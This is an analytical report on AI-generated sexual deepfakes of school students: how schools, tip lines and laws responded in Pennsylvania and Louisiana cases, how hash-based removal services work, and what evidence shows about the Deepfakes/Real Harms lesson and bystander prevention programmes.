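Families of 13 of the girls are suing the school in federal court. In their latest complaint, filed on 23 November 2026, they allege that the school did little more to investigate than interview the accused boy. They say staff did not question other students, examine any devices or warn the parents of possible victims, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

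The school denies that it neglected a legal duty. In its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, it argued that the tip had already gone through the attorney general's office, a law enforcement agency that could have referred the case to local police (WHP 580, *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit*, 2026). The school also says it investigated and sent its findings to that office in December 2023.

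A spokesperson for the office told Scolforo in 2024 that its team sends tips to "the respective law enforcement or school personnel" and had done so with this one. He did not say whether the team had sent it to any police force.

If the school's account is accurate, two institutions had the tip and each could have assumed the other was handling it. In the bystander model, this would be a failure by adults, rather than students, at the third step, taking responsibility. A tip line can make this worse if it sends the same tip to several places without naming the person who must respond.

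Pennsylvania requires school staff to report suspected child abuse, but the district attorney concluded that no employee at the school had committed a crime by failing to report, because the state's definition of abuse exempted harm by one child to another. She asked legislators to change the law.

They did so two years later with House Bill 2474, which the governor signed in October 2026. The law requires mandated reporters, such as teachers, to tell the state's child abuse hotline about any child sexual abuse material they learn of, even if a minor made it. State officials must then forward the report to law enforcement, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026). The bill's sponsor said it leaves "no guesswork" about whether the child meant it or whether the image is real, according to WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules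 After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026). The law takes effect 90 days after signing.

The new law would probably have brought in the police in November 2023, but it is less certain what they could have done. Pennsylvania did not explicitly outlaw AI-made sexual images of children until October 2024, too late to apply to this case, according to a headline collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1623* (2026). Prosecutors relied on older offences, and a defence lawyer said the case had left interesting legal questions unresolved. Still, a detective's visit might have frightened the boys into stopping, and a search of their phones would have revealed many of the victims months earlier.

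Mandatory reporting also has a drawback, because a girl who tells a teacher about an image can no longer expect the teacher to keep the matter inside the school. Some students will find that reassuring, while others may tell nobody because they don't want to get a friend arrested. Pennsylvania could check for this by comparing how often students come forward before and after the law takes effect.

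### Louisiana: adults who could not find the picture

The second case was at Sixth Ward Middle School, a public school in Lafourche Parish. AI-made nudes of a 13-year-old girl and her friends began to circulate among boys there on 26 August 2025, according to the girl's father, whose account appears in Straight Arrow News' *How deepfake nudes of a Louisiana teen led to her expulsion*. The girls went to a guidance counsellor and then to the sheriff's deputy assigned to the school, and no tip line was involved.

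The images were on Snapchat, where messages disappear shortly after someone views them, and the adults could not find any. Fortune (2025) reports that the principal doubted they existed. At the end of the school day, the girl got on the bus and saw a classmate showing one of the pictures to a friend. She attacked a boy and invited others to join in. A video of the fight also shows two boys hitting him.

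The school sent the girl to a discipline hearing three weeks later and expelled her. She spent more than ten weeks away from the school. On the day of the hearing, officers charged one boy with ten counts of unlawfully disseminating AI-made images, under a new state law. A second boy later faced the same charges. The sheriff's office declined to charge the girl over the fight, citing the "totality of the circumstances", according to Raw Story's *Girl expelled for hitting boy she said posted AI nudes of her*.

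Her father told reporters that she began skipping meals at the alternative school and stopped finishing her work. The school then wanted to keep her there for another 12 weeks because of the work she had missed. In a joint statement, the sheriff and the school superintendent said people who saw the bus video on Facebook were outraged and wanted those who fought to be "held accountable". The punishment for the fight may have come first partly because anyone could watch the video of it, while adults could see almost no trace of the abuse that led to it.

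A school has good reason to punish violence, even when it was provoked, but this school's earlier response is harder to defend. Several girls reported the same thing on the same day, and the staff could have acted on that without seeing a picture. They could have asked each girl who had shown her the image, spoken separately to the students she named, called the parents and made sure the girls didn't ride a bus with the boys they had accused. Asking to see the image is also the wrong way to test a report, because a girl who saves a copy as proof may be breaking the law.

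### What the two cases have in common

In both schools, someone reported the abuse soon after other students saw it. Reporting did not end it, because adults in Lancaster relied on the accused boy's denial and adults in Louisiana relied on their own failure to find the images. Both kinds of evidence were easy to dispute, since the maker of a fake nude will usually deny it and an image on a disappearing-message app will usually be gone. A school that requires a confession or a picture before it acts will drop many true reports.

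These cases don't show how often schools fail in this way, because a case that a principal resolves quickly rarely makes the news. But other families in Pennsylvania describe similar delays. In the Council Rock district, parents of targeted girls told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that administrators waited five days to contact the police. According to WHYY's *Real world consequences*, a parent in Radnor told the governor that police and the school "did not know how to respond".

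A principal can call the police or a parent on the day a report arrives, even if, as schools reasonably argue, they have no role in criminal investigations and little power over what students do off campus.

The adults' response matters as much as students' willingness to speak. If students report 20 of every 100 incidents and adults act effectively on half of those reports, 10 incidents get an effective response. Doubling either rate would raise that to 20.

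| | Incidents reported | Share that adults act on | Incidents acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Students report twice as often | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Adults act on every report | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Both changes | 40 | 100% | 40 |

With these invented numbers, a campaign that doubles reporting achieves no more than a staff that follows up every report it already receives. The campaign may also do harm if the staff are not ready. In the second row, 20 students have come forward and seen nothing useful happen, up from 10 at the start, and each may tell friends that reporting is pointless. A school therefore has reason to prepare its staff before it asks students to report more.

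### Why students keep quiet

After fake nudes spread at Westfield High School in New Jersey in 2023, the founders of Human Factor, a conflict-resolution firm, spent two days interviewing people in the town. They then surveyed more than 1,000 students, educators and parents across the country. In a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, students said they would not report an image they saw in a group chat because they feared getting into trouble. They said they would confront the maker only if they knew that person well.

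The article does not give the share of students who felt this way, and the firm paid for its own research and designed exercises for schools based on it. Still, students have some reason to fear getting into trouble. A student in a group chat receives whatever the other members post, whether she wants it or not. If someone posts a sexual image of a classmate under 18, she may have illegal material on her phone, and reporting it means admitting that.

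A school could reduce this fear by promising in writing not to punish students who report an image promptly and have not passed it on. It cannot make that promise for the police, but prosecutors could adopt the same policy and tell students about it.

Some students are also afraid to tell their parents. Laura Tierney, who runs a company that teaches students about social media, told Hollingsworth (2026), in *AP report*, that many children expect their parents to overreact or take away their phones. Taking the phone would punish a child for telling the truth and cut a teenager off from friends. A parent who wants to hear about such images could promise in advance not to take the phone away.

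Other students fear their peers. Earlier studies found that classmates often disliked those who told teachers, and boys in English workshops worried about being called a snitch. An anonymous tip line eases this fear, but less in a small chat. If four students see an image and one of them made it, the maker has only three suspects, while in a chat with 150 members it is much harder to guess who reported it. Reporting may therefore be riskiest in the small groups where these images often appear first.

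Targets have other reasons to stay silent. Two-thirds of the students in Human Factor's survey said they would probably assume a realistic picture was real, especially if they thought the girl was the type to share one, and only a third said they would ask her. A student in Illinois said the target would be bullied "even if it was debunked as a fake image". A girl who expects this may reasonably worry that the interviews and rumours that come with an investigation will make more people aware of the picture.

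There is less direct evidence on students who stay silent because they expect nothing to happen. The Louisiana girls asked two adults for help on the same day and got none, and their classmates presumably learned not to expect any. Sameer Hinduja, who co-directs the Cyberbullying Research Center, wants schools to explain their deepfake policies better, partly so that students don't think the staff are "completely oblivious" and that students can act with impunity. A clear policy may also encourage witnesses to report, if they can see that staff follow it.

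These reasons call for different remedies, so a school should find out which reasons keep its own students from reporting. Anonymity would help a student who fears being called a snitch, but not one who thinks the staff will ignore her.

### How ready teachers are

Wei, Yeung and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 middle and high school teachers in ten American states in the summer of 2024 for *We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this*. None knew of a case at their own school, though one suspected it was already happening, and most expected the problem to grow. The teachers asked for better ways to report, more teaching about consent and updated technology policies. They disagreed about how to punish students who make the images.

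Seventeen volunteers, five of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts, cannot represent a country's teachers, but the interviews are more useful for showing what teachers are unsure about. A teacher who has never seen a case may have only a few minutes to decide whether a fake picture counts as child abuse, whom to call and what to tell the girl.

Administrators have had the same doubts. Wei and colleagues collected news reports of cases at ten American schools. At one school, officials delayed telling the police because they did not know whether the duty to report covered synthetic images. At another, the superintendent said the school's "hands were tied" because the events had not happened on its grounds.

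Some schools have since settled these questions in advance. *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying* (Banerji, 2026) describes Buffalo Grove High School in Illinois, where one associate principal is responsible for acting on reports of deepfakes. Illinois now tells all schools to cover deepfakes in their cyberbullying policies. The principals Banerji interviewed will involve the police if they think a case needs investigating, and one also has the students involved meet before they share a classroom again.

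Naming one responsible person is an easy way for a school to avoid what may have happened in Lancaster, but nobody has tested whether schools that do this stop images sooner. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Banerji that even an adult's first reaction can affect how a student recovers. A named person can at least prepare for that moment, unlike a teacher who hears the news between lessons.

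### What tip lines have achieved

Many American states run tip lines like Pennsylvania's, mainly to prevent shootings and suicides. Students usually report through an app, a website or a phone number. Staff at a crisis centre read messages around the clock and forward each one to a team at the school, and also to the police if a life may be in danger. Pennsylvania's line is based on Say Something, a training and reporting system developed by Sandy Hook Promise, a nonprofit founded by families of children killed in the 2012 school shooting in Connecticut.

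One randomised trial has tested the system. Hsing-Fang Hsieh and colleagues at the University of Michigan assigned 19 middle schools in the Miami area to Say Something or to a comparison group, and published favourable results in 2022. The trial is better evidence than any count of tips, but 19 schools is a small number for a trial of this type, and the results rely on student surveys. The training teaches students to spot warning signs of violence and self-harm, so the trial does not show whether they would report a fake nude, or whether reporting one would limit its spread.

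State records cover far more students but are harder to interpret. Pennsylvania's tip line received more than 23,000 tips in its first six months, starting in January 2019, and bullying was the most common subject. In North Carolina, Thulin and colleagues (2024) analysed about 18,000 tips sent over four years, and around one in ten mentioned a firearm. Students use these services to report everyday cruelty as well as emergencies, so it is plausible that they would also report AI-made images, as at least one person did in the Lancaster case.

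As with school disciplinary records, a rise in tips may reflect more reporting rather than more abuse. To judge whether reporting has improved, a state would need to know how many incidents students saw and what share they reported. Tip lines do not collect the first figure, but an anonymous survey could.

False reports seem to be a smaller problem than many parents fear. Colorado's tip line, Safe2Tell, has usually classed around 2% or 3% of its tips as false. But it counts a tip as false only if the information is untrue and the sender meant to hurt or bully someone, which excludes honest mistakes and reports that nobody could confirm. Many deepfake reports will go unconfirmed because the image has often vanished by the time an adult looks, and a school should not treat those reports as hoaxes.

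The share of tips that led to useful action is even harder to determine. A centre can count the messages it forwarded, and by that measure the Lancaster tip was a success because it reached the school. A better record would include the outcome of each tip. For an AI-made image, that would mean recording whether someone spoke to the target within a day, whether the image stopped spreading and whether its maker did it again. Without such figures, a state cannot tell whether its tip line protects students.

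The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such cases, told Hollingsworth that AI-generated abuse images reported to its CyberTipline rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 440,000 in the first half of 2025. Most reports to the CyberTipline come from technology companies, which US law requires to report the material they find, so the increase shows little about students who make or report such images.

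Surveys of students' intentions cannot settle the matter either, since intentions did not match behaviour in some of the bystander trials. A trial of a reporting campaign should measure at least three things separately: how many students who saw an image told an adult, what the adult did, and how many students were targeted again.

### Removing an image with a digital fingerprint

Even a school that acts quickly cannot delete a picture from a website. Two free services can help get it removed, and a young person can use them without waiting for a school. NCMEC runs Take It Down, which is separate from the Take It Down Act. In Britain, the helpline Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, run Report Remove.

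Both rely on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from an image file. The same file always produces the same code, but nobody can rebuild the picture from it. A platform that receives the code can compare it with the codes of images its users upload. Some types of hash still match after small changes, such as resizing, but heavier edits can prevent a match.

Take It Down is for sexual images of someone who was under 18 at the time, so an adult can still use it for an old picture. The user selects the file, and her phone or computer calculates the code, so the picture never leaves her device. Report Remove is for people under 18 in the UK. They send the image or a link to the Internet Watch Foundation, where trained analysts look at it before creating the code. This takes more trust because a stranger sees the picture, but it also means someone has checked it before platforms start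 blocking it.

Either service can act on a fake as well as a real photo, because the calculation is the same. But while a girl who took a nude picture of herself probably has the file, one whose classmate made the picture may never have had a copy. Without the file or a link to it, no code can be calculated. The Louisiana girls probably couldn't have completed this first step, because their pictures had vanished from Snapchat.

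Private chats are the biggest gap. Matching works only on platforms that have agreed to take part and can see what their users send. Many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipients can open a message, and the company cannot check its images for matches. Matching also cannot reach copies that students save to their phones or show to friends in person.

A maker can also get around a block by generating another fake from the same photo. The new picture has a different code, so the target has to find it and start again. The services are therefore most useful when a small number of files have reached large public platforms, and when the target fears that they will resurface years later. When an image spreads from phone to phone within a school, the students who hold copies have to delete them.

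## Deepfakes/Real Harms: a ten-minute lesson tested on deepfake abuse

Tip lines and removal services can act only after someone has made an image. Researchers at University College Cork in Ireland have tried to reach people earlier with Deepfakes/Real Harms, a free online lesson for anyone who might make, share or watch a sexual deepfake. In three experiments, the lesson weakened beliefs that excuse this abuse and reduced some of the participants' intentions to take part in it. These experiments are the most direct evidence so far on preventing sexual deepfakes. But the researchers measured what people said they would do, and they have not yet tested the lesson on school students.

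### Three stories and six myths

University College Cork's *Deepfakes/Real Harms Toolkit* contains the full lesson. After a short video, participants read three stories in which they play a part themselves:

- **A joke in a group chat.** A friend makes a fake video of Laura and Jamie, who may be dating, in an intimate scene from a romantic comedy. The participant likes the video. Laura and Jamie leave the chat, and the participant writes Jamie an apology.
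- **A private fake.** Doug, a family friend, has been editing the participant's cousin Zoe into pornographic videos. He thinks this is harmless because he shows them to nobody. Zoe finds out, and the participant writes to Doug to explain why she is upset.
- **A celebrity.** The participant forwards a fake video that mocks a star they dislike, then sees her crying in an interview, where she also mentions pornographic fakes of herself. The participant writes about how this feels for a public figure.

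Each answer must be at least 15 words long. A short correction follows, for example that a video made as a joke can still humiliate someone.

The writing tasks are also practice for bystanders. In two of the stories, the participant has already encouraged the maker by liking or forwarding a video, as a student in a group chat might, and in writing to Doug the participant rehearses confronting a friend. University College Cork's *The Deepfakes/Real Harms Toolkit*, the project's web page, suggests that the lesson can help people speak up to their peers. However, the experiments mainly measured participants' beliefs and their own intentions to watch, share or create deepfakes, which do not show whether they would object when a friend did so.

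At the end, participants rate how much they agree with six myths: that deepfakes are harmless as jokes, harmless unless someone believes they are real, harmless if nobody posts them online, acceptable if the target is a celebrity, acceptable if there are no legal consequences, and more deserved by some people than by others. These appear to be the six items of a scale the team developed with 1,080 people. *The Development and Validation of the Deepfake Myth Acceptance Scale (DMAS)* gives the scale's reliability (Cronbach's alpha) as 0.87. That implies an average correlation of about 0.53 between pairs of items, so people who accept one myth tend to accept the others.

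People who believed the myths more strongly were also more likely to have watched, shared or created deepfakes, and to intend to do so in future. The correlation was moderate. Edith Cowan University's *Attitudes not personality may drive deepfake pornography creation* describes a similar result. In a survey of 213 heterosexual men, those who minimised or excused harmful behaviour were more willing to make sexual deepfakes, while narcissism and similar traits made no difference. Both studies support a lesson that addresses beliefs, but neither shows that the beliefs come first, since a man who already watches deepfakes may adopt the myths to feel better about it.

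### What the experiments found

An experiment can show whether changing the beliefs also changes the intentions. *Deepfake/Real Harms* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,628 participants in total. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their plans in advance to make it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Some of the tests focused on people at higher risk of committing the abuse, whom Twomey defines in *Designing Responsibly To Stop Deepfake Abuse Perpetration* as men aged 18 to 45 who have watched pornography online.

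The lesson reduced belief in the myths but only "partly" reduced intentions to watch, share or create sexual deepfakes. The abstract reports a lasting effect only on intentions to watch them, at follow-ups between one week and one month later. The other effects may also have lasted, but the study is weak evidence that the lesson keeps people from making deepfakes. University College Cork's launch statement, *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026), is less precise and describes lower intentions to engage in harmful uses generally, with effects still evident weeks later.

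Few people make sexual deepfakes, so a real effect on making them would be hard to detect. The three experiments had about 540 participants each on average. If half of them took the lesson, an experiment of that size could reliably detect a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations between the two groups' final answers. As an invented example, suppose people rate their intention to make a sexual deepfake from 1 to 7, and 90% choose 1 and 10% choose 4. The average is 1.3 and the standard deviation is 0.9. If the lesson persuaded half of those who would choose 4 to choose 1 instead, the average would fall by only 0.15, or 0.17 standard deviations, and the experiment would have only about an even chance of finding a significant effect. Watching sexual deepfakes is probably more common, so there is more room for it to fall.

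A lasting effect on whether people watch deepfakes could matter in schools, because the people who make them often want an audience. But adults and students tend to come across them differently. In a British survey of 1,700 people, 41% of men who had seen a sexual deepfake of a stranger had seen one on a pornography site, according to *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), a statement from the National Police Chiefs' Council. A man can choose not to visit such a site, but a student in a group chat may see a fake nude of a classmate without choosing to, and what matters then is whether she laughs, forwards it, deletes it or tells someone.

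### Why lower intentions may not mean less abuse

The lesson also makes it easy to guess the approved answers. Participants read that a fake made as a joke can be harmful, and then rate the statement that deepfakes are harmless when they are just jokes. Some may repeat what they have just read. The later follow-ups reduce this problem because participants have had time to forget the wording, but they may still remember what the researchers hoped to hear.

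Intentions are also a poor measure for people who never planned to make an image. *There is nothing fake about the harm*, an interview study, found that some makers started out of curiosity and experimentation, helped by how little effort it took. One man said, "I just Googled it." If he had been surveyed a week earlier about whether he intended to make a sexual deepfake, he might have truthfully said no. The lesson could still help someone like him if he remembered Zoe's story while the website was open, but a survey of intentions would not detect that benefit.

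The lesson would probably do less to deter people who want to cause harm. One boy in Thorn's 2024 survey had made a fake nude to get revenge on people who bullied him. Proof that these images hurt people would hardly deter him, since he meant to hurt them. The lesson seems better suited to students who act on a dare, out of curiosity or for a laugh, because they may not have thought about the target at all.

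Researchers can measure behaviour directly without exposing anyone to real abuse. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), they set up a decoy website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography. The study covered 474 men aged 18 to 30 who tried to enter the site. Researchers randomly assigned each man to go straight to the landing page or to see one of three warnings first, and recorded whether he went on. *Think Twice Before You Search* applies the idea of warnings to searches for intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones. A similar decoy for a nudify tool could test whether the Cork lesson changes what adults do. Using one on children would be much harder to justify, so a school trial would probably have to rely on anonymous reports from students who make, receive or appear in the images.

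### What a school version would need

University College Cork's *Our Intervention* says the team has tested the lesson on adults, including a large sample of university students, and plans a trial in secondary schools. No school trial or independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Some of the lesson would need little change for school students. They know group chats like the one in Laura and Jamie's story, although the video there is a romantic scene, not a nude. Doug, a drunk adult who edits pornography, would have to be closer to the students' age. The celebrity could become a student from another year. In the Edith Cowan survey, men were more willing to make sexual deepfakes of celebrities than of people they knew, perhaps because they felt less sympathy for someone distant. If that also applies within a school, students who barely know the target most need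 to imagine her reaction.

Teaching the lesson in schools would also solve a problem Twomey raises, how to reach the people most likely to commit the abuse. Few of them would look for the lesson online, but a teacher can give it to a whole class. However, students who have to take part may be less receptive than adults who volunteered. One participant quoted by the university liked that the lesson was not "judgmental or preachy" and called it "more like a pause button". That is encouraging, given how defensive some boys became in the English workshops, but a university would choose favourable comments for its own website.

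The lesson might also need to correct students' beliefs about the law. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 20% of teenagers thought it was legal for someone under 18 to make a deepfake nude of another minor. Boys and girls were equally likely to think so. The Cork lesson mentions a man who went to prison in Britain for making abuse images of children for his own use, but an American 14-year-old may not realise that the law applies to him too.

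### What young people think of sexual deepfakes

Most young people already reject the idea that these images are harmless. Thorn asked whether deepfake nudes of real people harm the person shown.

| Teenagers surveyed | Yes | It depends | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys, 13–14 | 82% | 7% | 10% |
| Girls, 13–14 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Boys, 15–17 | 81% | 10% | 10% |
| Girls, 15–17 | 84% | 7% | 9% |

Boys and girls mostly agree. The largest gap between them is 8 percentage points, at ages 13 and 14. With only 146 boys and 130 girls in that age group, the margin of error is also about 8 points, so the gap may be due to chance.

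The Cork lesson centres on the myth that deepfakes do no harm because they are fake. This was the most common reason Thorn's respondents gave for seeing no harm, but only about 29 people gave it, which is 28% of the 102 who saw no harm and 2% of the whole sample. More students may half-believe it, since Thorn asked for reasons in their own words and many gave none. Still, a school that spends a whole lesson on this myth may be telling most students something they already accept, that fake images can cause harm.

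Thorn also asked the 194 people who saw no harm, or thought it depended, what would make them more likely to see harm. The most common answer, at 40%, was that viewers believed the image was real. Thorn suggests that campaigns could use answers like this. A teacher could point out that classmates often mistake a fake for a real photo. But this argument supports another of the six myths, that a deepfake hurts only if someone believes it. A boy who accepts it might conclude that labeling the picture "fake" makes it acceptable. It would be safer to add that the target has lost control over a sexual picture of herself whether or not anyone is fooled.

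Disapproving of deepfake nudes is also different from seeing them as harmful. One 13-year-old boy told Thorn that making them was of course wrong, but he did not think they harmed anyone. Others may know that an image is harmful and still enjoy it. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey of adults in three regions by Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues. Men who saw such images were more often amused or aroused, while women were far more likely to feel empathy for the person shown and disgust at the creator. If teenagers react the same way, a boy could sincerely say in a survey that these images do harm and then laugh at one in a chat.

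The British police survey measured approval more directly. One in four respondents saw nothing wrong with creating and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, or felt neutral about it. Those who found it acceptable were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography and to hold misogynistic views. In a scenario where someone makes an intimate deepfake of a partner and shares it after an argument, 13% thought this should be both legal and morally acceptable, and another 9% were neutral. The survey covered the general public, so approval among school students could be higher or lower.

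Quoting "one in four" to students could make the abuse look normal. A school could instead use the same survey to tell them that most people do not consider the abuse acceptable.

### Whether students misjudge one another

Norm correction requires that most young people disapprove of sexual deepfakes, and the surveys suggest they do. The surveys do not show whether students realise this, because respondents gave only their own views and did not estimate other people's.

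A mistaken belief is plausible because a small minority can be present in almost every chat. In Thorn's survey, 19% of teenage boys did not give a clear yes to the question about harm. If 12 boys joined a chat at random, the chance that at least one came from that group would be 92%, but the chance that most did would be only about 0.3%. A few boys joking in each chat could therefore make the disapproving majority feel alone.

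Real chats form among friends, though, and some of these groups probably do approve. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, based on interviews with ten makers and 15 targets, links the abuse partly to male peer support, with makers gaining praise and status from other men. Norm correction would backfire in such a group.

The Cork lesson already includes a little norm correction. Participants read that most people consider it morally wrong to make deepfakes of someone without consent, especially someone they know. But a 15-year-old may care much more about what the friends who will see his post think than about the views of strangers. Everyone who took the lesson read both these lines and the stories, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of the two.

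A school could adapt the lesson by having a class complete it together and then showing the anonymous answers on a screen, much as Your Voice Your View did with clickers. Students would form their own view and also see their classmates' disapproval. A test of whether students misjudge one another should ask about their closest friends as well as their whole year group. It should also ask whether those friends would back someone who objected, since Spanish students who expected support were more likely to defend a target.

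### How platforms and online crowds have responded

Twomey describes a 2024 test of reporting on the social media platform X. Sexual deepfakes reported as non-consensual content were still online three weeks later, while those reported as copyright violations came down within two days. The test took place before the US Take It Down Act set a 48-hour deadline for removal, so X may respond faster now. But it shows that a bystander's report can fail because of the category she picks.

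Twomey also cites research in which AI could occasionally reconstruct a picture from its hash, the code that removal services use to find copies. Hashes are therefore less private than the services imply, although a target may reasonably accept the risk if an image is already spreading.

Bystanders have sometimes acted without waiting for a platform to act. When explicit deepfakes of Taylor Swift filled hashtags about her on X, formerly Twitter, fans flooded them with harmless posts to make the images harder to find. Their numbers protected them, and most did not know the people they were opposing. A student who objects in an eight-person group chat has neither advantage, and burying a picture under new messages would not remove it from anyone's phone.

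## How large the effects are and how long they last

The Deepfakes/Real Harms experiments followed people for a month at most and measured their intentions. Most school trials ran longer and measured abuse itself, but their questions differed so much that the results are hard to compare. Pooled reviews suggest that prevention programmes change attitudes and intentions more than behaviour. These programmes may reduce sexual violence among adolescents by about a sixth, though that figure also covers self-defence training, dating lessons and other programmes that are not mainly about bystanders.

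### The trials side by side

The table groups the main results by what the researchers measured. A ratio below 1 means less abuse with the programme. The ratios for Bringing in the Bystander are inverted to match.

| Measure | Programme | Result | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Green Dot | Acceptance of sexual violence 0.12 standard deviations lower | Year 4, programme still running |
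| | Bringing in the Bystander | Denial of the problem 0.24 standard deviations lower | 1 year |
| Intention | Coaching Boys Into Men, high school | 0.12 points higher after the season, then 0.04 (not significant) | 1 year |
| | Deepfakes/Real Harms | Lasting fall only in intentions to watch sexual deepfakes | Up to 1 month |
| Stepping in | Coaching Boys Into Men, high school | 0.25 points higher after the season, then 0.04 (not significant) | 1 year |
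| | Coaching Boys Into Men, middle school | About 50% more | 1 year |
| | KiVa, Finland | More defending halfway through the year, none by the end | End of school year |
| Abuse committed | Green Dot | Rate ratio 0.79 | Year 4, programme still running |
| | Bringing in the Bystander | Harassment or stalking: odds ratio 0.60 at two months, then 0.66 (not significant) | 1 year |
| | Your Voice Your View | Ratio 1.24 (not significant) | 6 months |
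| | Shifting Boundaries, building changes only | Sexual violence against peers: odds ratio 0.53 | About 6 months |
| | Coaching Boys Into Men, high school | About 15 fewer admissions of partner abuse per 100 athletes | 1 year |
| | Coaching Boys Into Men, middle school | Combined abuse score not significant | 1 year |
| | Manhood 2.0 | Odds ratio 1.32 (not significant) | 9 months |
| | South African norms programme | 71% before, 55% at one month, 68% at six | 6 months |
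| | Greek sexting lessons | Forwarding 0.11 standard deviations lower (not significant) | 6 months |
| Abuse suffered | KiVa, Finland | 8.9% regularly bullied, against 12.7% | End of school year |
| Recorded conflict | Roots | 25% lower (not significant) | End of school year |

The programmes can't be ranked by these figures because they measure different behaviour. Green Dot's 0.79 refers to students who admitted pressured, forced or incapacitated sex, while the 0.53 for Shifting Boundaries comes from a broader measure that included grabbing or kicking someone in the private parts. Grabbing and kicking may be easier to reduce, especially with an adult nearby.

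### What the pooled reviews found

*Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault among adolescents* (Kettrey, Marx and Tanner-Smith, 2019) reviewed 27 studies, 21 of them randomised trials, for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes reviews of social programmes. Only five of the studies took place in secondary schools, and the other 22 were in colleges or universities. The table gives standardised mean differences with 95% intervals, and a positive number favours the programme.

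| Outcome | One to four months later | Six months to a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's ability to help | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.68), 9 studies | 0.13 (−0.14 to 0.40), 1 study |
| Intention to step in | 0.41 (0.15 to 0.68), 6 studies | 0.23 (0.03 to 0.43), 3 studies |
| Stepping in | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.36), 11 studies | 0.12 (−0.08 to 0.32), 4 studies |
| Committing less sexual assault | 0.33 (−0.70 to 1.36), 2 studies | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.30), 4 studies |

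The evidence is strongest for bystander intervention. Students reported how often they had done things like walking a drunk friend home from a party. The effect size was 0.27, meaning the average student in the programme group scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. After six months, the estimate was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant.

Kettrey and colleagues concluded that bystander training had similar effects on stepping in for adolescents and college students, and that secondary schools might therefore want to start it early. The evidence that the effects are similar is weak. They estimated that the effect was 0.16 smaller in secondary schools, more than half the average effect. The difference was not significant, but its interval ran from 0.38 smaller to 0.05 larger, so the training may well be less effective in secondary schools.

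Kettrey and Marx (2020), in *Effects of bystander sexual assault prevention programs on promoting intervention skills*, analysed 19 studies covering 7,920 people to look more closely at the steps a bystander must go through. Programmes clearly helped participants to recognise that a situation called for action (0.77), but had no significant effect on noticing the situation (0.01), taking responsibility (0.29) or knowing how to help (0.51). Participants nevertheless stepped in more (0.22). Kettrey and Marx therefore doubted that the skills produce the behaviour. They may be right, but only four studies measured each of the other three skills, and the interval for knowing how to help ran from −0.52 to 1.54, which is compatible with a large improvement.

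A later review, *Effects of Campus Sexual Assault Prevention Programs on Attitudes and Behaviors* (Kettrey, Thompson and colleagues, 2023), combined 80 studies of campus programmes of all kinds, not just those for bystanders. It found a small reduction in victimisation (0.15) but no significant effect on perpetration. Participants may have learned to protect themselves from people who never took the course. Perpetration may also have fallen, but perpetrators may not have reported it accurately.

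*Preventing Sexual Violence* (Porat, Gantman and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest review of efforts to prevent sexual violence, covering 1985 to 2018. It gathered 331 evaluations, fewer than half of which measured behaviour, according to *Programs to Prevent Sexual Violence Show No Evidence of Curbing Assaults*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science. On average, attitudes, beliefs and knowledge improved by 0.37 standard deviations, but behaviour improved by only 0.07. The improvement was 0.03 for perpetration and 0.05 for victimisation, and neither was statistically significant.

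Porat and colleagues also checked whether programmes that changed ideas more also changed behaviour more. Across 62 studies that measured both, the correlation was only 0.14 and not significant. They argue that researchers have mistakenly focused on changing ideas for decades and should test ways of changing behaviour directly, for example by redesigning physical spaces. The building changes in Shifting Boundaries are one of the few examples in schools.

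Official labels can hide this difference between ideas and behaviour. CrimeSolutions rates bystander programmes as a group "Effective", but only for increasing confidence and intentions to step in and for reducing belief in rape myths (false ideas that excuse rape or blame its victims). It gives them a lower rating, "Promising", for actually stepping in, and no rating for perpetration. A head teacher who sees only "Effective" could assume that the programmes reduce assaults.

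Even the rating for rape myths has a weak basis, because it relies on an effect of 0.38 at six to seven months in the Campbell review. The interval and other statistics printed with that figure are identical to those of a separate analysis at one to four months, and they fit the six studies in that earlier analysis rather than the four at six to seven months. The number looks like a copying error, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasted.

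### Two verdicts on perpetration

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the Campbell review's figures on perpetration. Kettrey and colleagues found no evidence that bystander programmes reduce perpetration, and suggested that the programmes may suit potential bystanders but not potential perpetrators. In *Bystander Interventions to Prevent Sexual Assault*, a 2023 report for Britain's Youth Endowment Fund, Gaffney, Jolliffe and White described the programmes as effective. They converted the same estimates into reductions in perpetration of 40.5% after three to four months and 14% after six to twelve months.

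Neither conclusion fits the data well. Under Gaffney and colleagues' assumptions, the interval around the 14% runs from a 38% reduction to a 16% increase. The interval around the 40.5% runs from a 90% reduction to a rate two and a half times as high. The estimate and interval behind the 40.5% are also identical to those in the review's results on knowing how to help, so one of the two may be a mistake.

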